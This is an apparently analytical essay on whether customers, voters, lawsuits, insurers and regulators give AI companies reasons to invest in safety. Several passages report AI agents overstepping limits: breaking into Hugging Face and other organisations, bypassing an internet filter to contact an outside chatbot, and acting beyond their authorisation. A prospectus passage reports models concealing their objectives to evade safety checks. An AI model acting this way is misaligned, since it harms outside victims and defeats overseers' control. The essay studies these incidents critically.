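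People may also keep using a chatbot they distrust because they distrust the other companies too. Roy Morgan's chief executive, Michele Levine, told Information Age that distrust of Google doesn't mean "everyone stops using Google tomorrow". She thinks distrust makes a brand more vulnerable once good alternatives appear. Her company similarly warns that OpenAI has little goodwill to fall back on after a serious failure.

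The updating rule from the trust experiments gives some reason to doubt that warning. A failure surprises people less if they expected little, so it lowers their trust by less. The wrong answer that took the user in that example from 80% to 64% would take an equally inexperienced user who started at 40% only to 32%. Low trust is dangerous for a company mainly when many users are already close to leaving, because even a small drop is then enough to make them leave.

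People also seem to distrust the companies more than the products. YouGov's *As OpenAI reportedly prepares an IPO* reports that ChatGPT's general impression score is 10.7 among British consumers who know it, where anything above zero is positive. American voters' opinion of OpenAI is clearly negative. The two countries may differ, but Australians' complaints to Roy Morgan also concern OpenAI's business conduct far more than what ChatGPT tells them. In US interviews that YouGov conducted with an AI interviewer, 32% of respondents brought up corporate responsibility, mostly in negative terms. If people do distrust the companies more, even a chatbot that behaved perfectly well would not remove most of the distrust.

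Distrust is a poor guide to what people buy in other markets too. Amazon, Temu and Shein are among Australia's 20 most distrusted brands, but Information Age's *Australians splash billions on Black Friday sales* reports that shoppers seem willing to overlook their distrust for a bargain. The share of Australians who think Amazon offers good value rose from 29% in June 2022 to 40% in late 2026. Some people who distrust these companies may shop elsewhere, but too few to seriously hurt sales.

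### Whether people tell AI companies apart

A careful company can profit from its care only if people know which company it is. Many polls can't test whether people know this, because they ask for one judgement of the whole industry. For example, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans in November 2026 about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group.

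In May 2026, a poll asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), 59% chose none of them or were unsure, and Google came first with 10%. The same voters agreed more about older products, with 54% naming Google for online search and 34% naming Apple for privacy on phones. Veleonis, a consultancy that published the poll with the polling firm co/efficient, sells advice on public opinion and so has an interest in finding that companies need such advice.

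More voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favorably than unfavorably, by an average of 20 points. For Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI, unfavorable views outnumbered favorable ones by 20 to 42 points. These ratings seem to depend on whether people knew a company for something they liked before the AI boom, not on how carefully it develops AI. Anthropic had given up Pentagon business two months before the poll to keep limits on its models, and voters still viewed it negatively.

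The ratings of individual executives are harder to interpret. In the Veleonis poll, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had a net rating of −33 and OpenAI's Sam Altman had −51. Voters may be rewarding caution, but the gap could equally mean that fewer of them had heard of Amodei. For example, those ratings would result if 6% liked Amodei and 39% disliked him, while 10% liked Altman and 61% disliked him. About 86% of the people with an opinion of each man would then have a negative one.

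A poll of young Americans ranked Altman and Amodei in the opposite order. CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine industry figures to handle AI responsibly. About 75% distrusted Amodei and about 70% distrusted Altman, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella was distrusted least, at 65%. When distrust is this high for all nine, a difference of a few points is worth little to a company.

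Customers who have tried several assistants distinguish more between them. In Zou's survey of AI users, most of those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more. On YouGov's British index, ChatGPT scores 5.3 overall and the average AI brand scores −4.0 among people who know them. A careful firm can therefore probably earn its own reputation among experienced users and business buyers, though it mostly shares the industry's reputation among the general public.

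### How distrust costs companies through politics

People who dislike AI can vote against it even if they don't use it, and their votes count as much as those of heavy users, whose subscriptions give them more influence in the market. IPS Journal argues that AI companies should worry about this because they need data-centre permits as well as customers, and because widespread distrust tends to bring stricter regulation, as it did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

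Pew reported in September 2026 that candidates in both parties were debating data centres, AI regulation and jobs ahead of the midterm elections. An Annenberg Public Policy Center poll cited by Common Dreams (2026) found that more than 60% of Americans opposed building AI facilities in their area. In the Veleonis poll, 33% would oppose a nearby data centre whatever its details. A company needs to build data centres to serve more customers, so a few thousand residents who persuade a county board to refuse a permit may harm it more than a national boycott would.

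Unlike customers' choices, this pressure can represent people who don't use a product but are harmed by it. But it is poorly targeted as an incentive for value-aligned behaviour. Half of the voters in the Veleonis poll raised electricity, water or other environmental concerns about data centres. A company could answer those complaints by paying for its own power supply without making its models any safer. An assistant that did exactly what its users wanted might even increase the fear of unemployment, since employers could replace more people with it. A local ban on data centres also harms careful companies as much as careless ones.

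Legislators can write regulation that distinguishes between companies, and many people want more regulation. In the CNBC poll, 40% of young Americans wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36% preferred an independent body of experts, and only 8% wanted no regulation. In the Veleonis poll, 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation, but 83% did not trust Congress to regulate AI responsibly. Veleonis expects this to shift the pressure to the states, which decide on tax incentives, sites and electricity prices for data centres.

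Amodei has called the industry's unpopularity "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades. He doubts that public relations can fix it, and suggested that one of the few things that might win people over was "actually curing cancer". His account of the causes partly excuses his own industry, but the polls give it some support, since Australians distrusted Google long before it released a chatbot.

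## What AI companies spend on safety and promise under competition

AI companies have lost few customers over their failures, but they might still invest heavily in safety because they fear worse failures or because their founders and staff care about safety. Judging whether they invest enough requires an estimate of how much is enough.

### A yardstick for safety spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assessed the danger from AI much as governments assess dangerous roads. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, eliminating it would be worth about 5% of GDP a year, even if people place no value on future generations.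 For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

Money cannot eliminate the whole risk, however, so Jones built a model with assumptions about how much it can achieve.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
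| Part of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, recommended spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year. The average over the whole range is more than 8%, and in most cases the recommended amount is at least 1%. It is zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

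The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the assumptions in the table. Spending that share for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years' income and, by Jones's formula, lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a person's remaining life after those ten years at about 120 years' consumption, so reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years' consumption. The calculation seems to include the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years' cost is counted, even the first dollar of spending in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

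But the answer depends heavily on the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the full cost included and the other assumptions unchanged, the model's optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. The survey's questions were not limited to the next ten years, so that figure may overstate the case for spending now.

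*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what a planner acting for all of society would pay to eliminate the risk completely. Even at the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimate of about 1%, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. That figure is higher partly because the payment removes all of the risk, and partly because survivors in the model become extremely rich.

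No company could meet a standard of 1% of American GDP, which is about $290 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was $35 billion, and OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year by November. If both had spent all their revenue on safety, the total would have been about 0.3% of GDP.

A company also has far less reason to spend on safety than society does. Investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point protects about $12.5 billion of its shareholders' money. If each life is valued at $10 million, the same reduction is worth $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States.

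### What companies disclose

The leading AI companies do not publish safety budgets that outsiders can compare. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, but outsiders can't tell from that how many work on safety. Even a count of safety staff would be hard to interpret, because an engineer who trains a model to ignore malicious instructions is also improving the product.

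OpenAI made the most specific promise in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received anything close to that. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Jan Leike, who had co-led it with Ilya Sutskever, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold.

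*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that 5% of computing power currently goes to safety, 50% to research on more capable models, and 45% to customers. These figures are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. Gan contrasts them with a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

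Gan models whether a regulator that wants more computing power for safety should take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers makes service slower or scarcer now, while taking it from capability research delays better models but gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. In the model, capability research is the better source if it uses more than 64% of a lab's computing power. One leading lab's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that goes to capability research, the lab could do more safety work with little effect on its customers, but competition discourages this because the lab would risk falling behind.

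In Gan's scenario, if customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during 18 months of rapid AI progress, and most of the extra safety work comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

Safety budgets are mostly secret, so outside ratings rely on what companies disclose. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the unchecked development of superintelligence, published an expert panel's grades in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control systems more capable than people. The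 institute's campaigning is a reason for some caution about the absolute grades, but it does not explain why three companies did much better than the rest. Those three sell to many of the same kinds of customers as xAI and Meta, so competition has not pushed every company to the same standard.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Many companies publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will then require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. Some of the most important promises in these frameworks depend on what other companies do.

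In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It also said it would announce the adjustment publicly, check that overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

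The conditions have some value, especially the public announcement, which would let customers and journalists object. But the condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the situation is already bad. If a competitor's chatbot already helps terrorists design a virus, a second chatbot that does so adds less danger than the first. And although OpenAI promises to stay safer than a reckless competitor, the competitor's standards determine how far OpenAI may lower its own. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

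Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy seemed to promise more. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

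Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it expected to need, such as protecting its models from the most capable spy agencies, might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

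Williams and Freund note that the old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund conclude that an honest, weaker policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges without publishing similar reports.

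An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out what remains of the promise to delay. It mainly concerns "highly capable" models, those able to automate much of AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
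| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. Competition threatens safety most in that situation, which may also be the usual one. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead among paid models for long, and that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations where it has not promised to delay, but a customer or an employee could hardly hold it to that.

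### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, both companies accepted delays that their promises to customers did not require. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

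A second pause followed within a month. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

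OpenAI probably shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its customers. Businesses would be buying the agent to work inside their own systems, and would consider it defective if it exceeded its authority. The experienced users in Mittal and colleagues' study were especially reluctant to delegate again after an agent had bypassed security controls. OpenAI could therefore have shelved the model for purely commercial reasons.

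Commercial reasons explain the training pauses less well. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter of the break-in, so it had no obvious loss of customers to stop. Legal risk is a more plausible motive, since a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. Axios reported a Senate investigation in September, too late to explain the first pause, although OpenAI could have anticipated one. OpenAI also had a reason to pause under its own framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release for any system that reaches the "Critical" level of danger. OpenAI had said in early August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity.

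In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and reassigned engineers. Here too the direct victims were outsiders, and Anthropic stopped the activities most likely to harm more of them. Either fear of liability or genuine concern would have led to that decision. Halting evaluations also has a safety drawback, since a company that tests its models less may learn less about what they can do.

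A short pause in training may cost an AI company less than its computing commitments suggest. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for computing over seven to ten years, most of it whether or not it uses the machines. But Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has usually exceeded supply. A company in that position can use much of the spare capacity to serve customers during a pause, and may even earn more that month. A company that released nothing new for six months, however, could lose a great deal, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. The pauses of 2026 show that AI companies will accept delays of weeks, but they are poor evidence of what companies would do if safety required a year.

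### Amodei's conditional offer

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of development across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported. The other two proposals depended on competitors. Thezvi read the prospectus Anthropic filed in October and concluded that the company will not slow down alone.

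Fear of catastrophe may well have been part of the motive. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that people within the company share the concern. Staff may have added to the pressure. Shortly before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic depends on its staff to notice and report its failures. Under its policy, at least 200 employees have access to complete risk reports, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Staff who resign also take their skills to a competitor, which gives a company a business reason to listen to them.

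The offer could also be self-interested. An industry-wide slowdown would help the leading company stay ahead, and the essay appeared about six weeks before Anthropic asked the public to buy its shares. But a company that sincerely preferred a slower race but feared losing would make the same conditional offer. The evaluators are better evidence of sincerity than the essay because they could find something embarrassing.

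Public shareholders cannot simply remove Amodei for being cautious, contrary to the claim that investors would dismiss any chief executive who slowed down. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the law requires Anthropic to balance profit against its public purpose. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive for some time without new investors. Its founders have more freedom to slow down than most executives, and they have chosen to make any slowdown depend on their competitors. Shareholders are not forcing that choice on them, though the founders may be right that slowing down alone would achieve little.

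### Does rivalry make AI safer?

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) makes the most optimistic recent argument, that pressure to release better models has also created strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. His main example is Petri, an AI system that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. A third model scores the results. Developers can then change the training and see whether the score improves, much as they do with coding tests.

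Anthropic's Petri scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially during 2025, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress, even as capabilities rose. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people usually discover what is safe by trying things and correcting mistakes. Stopping development because the next step might be dangerous would also stop the learning that makes later steps safer.

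This is good evidence that alignment and capability can improve together, but weaker evidence that rivalry caused the improvement, because xAI, which Rinehart calls "a different story altogether", competes in the same market. The scores are also useful only if models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may therefore decline.

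Rinehart acknowledges that the trend might not continue as models become more capable. He wrote in April, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public. Those incidents partly fit Wildavsky's account of safety through trial and error, since both companies found weaknesses and tightened their controls. But the incidents harmed outsiders, and trial and error works only if people survive the mistakes.

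Anthropic calls its version of the argument a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good safeguard gives competitors a reason to adopt it too. In its February assessment, Anthropic says this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and some companies added filters against help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

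Anthropic says it could introduce its own filters and security measures "at reasonable costs". Safeguards like these also protect a company's name from an obvious disaster, and a business customer can ask whether a supplier has them. The race to the top seems to have stalled at safeguards that cost much more, which Anthropic moved from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Companies will copy a competitor's safeguard if it is cheap or helps them sell, but each has a reason to wait for the others if it would delay their next model.

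The International AI Safety Report describes a market failure in which developers do not bear the full cost of the harm their systems cause, and competition discourages them from spending time on tests that delay a release. Anthropic's prospectus supports this account, warning that safety measures could slow its progress compared with less constrained competitors. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quotes a further warning that AI-assisted research may improve Anthropic's models faster than the company can develop and check safety measures for them. Such warnings are partly legal protection, but Anthropic had no reason to invent a conflict between safety and speed that would make its shares less attractive.

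Skipping tests can also cost a company money. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the prospectus on capabilities that are discovered only after release and may force Anthropic to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". Suppose a month of extra testing costs $300 million in lost profit, and a withdrawal would cost $2 billion. Testing pays if it lowers the chance of a withdrawal by more than 15 percentage points. If a competitor's imminent release raises the cost of a month's delay to $900 million, the reduction has to exceed 45 points, so competition can lead a company to test less even if it still wants to avoid failure.

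### Lawsuits and insurance

The families suing OpenAI and Character.AI over suicides have helped bring about parental controls and age limits, but the threat of lawsuits may not be enough to make companies pay for every worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and prevents ten deaths. At the official value of $10 million a life, it is worth $100 million to society. If one in four of the families would have sued and won $10 million, the safeguard saves the company only $25 million, and a company that cared only about money would not pay for it. If awards were $30 million, the safeguard would save the company $75 million, which is more than it costs.

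If most victims never sue, awards have to be much larger than the harm in a single case. Courts can impose costs on that scale. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim that it had used pirated books. Authors could show which books Anthropic had copied, but a user who slowly became more dependent on a chatbot would find it much harder to show how it had harmed her.

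Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to harm from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that uses one can sell a business ordinary liability cover without paying for harm done by the business's chatbot. If a travel agency with $2 million in assets had a chatbot that caused $5 million of harm, an insurer providing full cover would pay the whole amount. Under the exclusion, the agency would lose all its assets and the victims would go without the other $3 million.

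The agency now has more reason to be careful, at least up to the $2 million it can lose. It may also demand that the AI provider promise compensation, which would give the provider more reason to train a safer model. But the exclusion removes an insurer that might have inspected the chatbot or charged less for a safer one. Insurers may be unable to do the same for AI developers. CBS News quotes a passage in which Anthropic doubts that insurers have the "expertise" to underwrite cover for a catastrophic incident.

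### Audits and fines

Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of AI developers. Like the certifier in the robot example, an auditor can raise the chance of detection, but the effect depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside review of whether it follows its policy. That review covers procedures but not whether they work, so a company with a weak policy could pass an audit of that kind every year.

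Laws that punish a company for breaking its published promises also give it a reason to promise less. This may be why Anthropic sets out its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its more ambitious goals voluntary. The fines are also small. California's law on frontier AI allows up to $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

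European fines are much larger. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, 3% of the past year's revenue is about $1 billion. If breaking the rules would let it release a model early and earn an extra $500 million in profit, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of paying it exceeded about 50%. If the regulator caught one violation in ten, the fine would outweigh only gains of up to $100 million.
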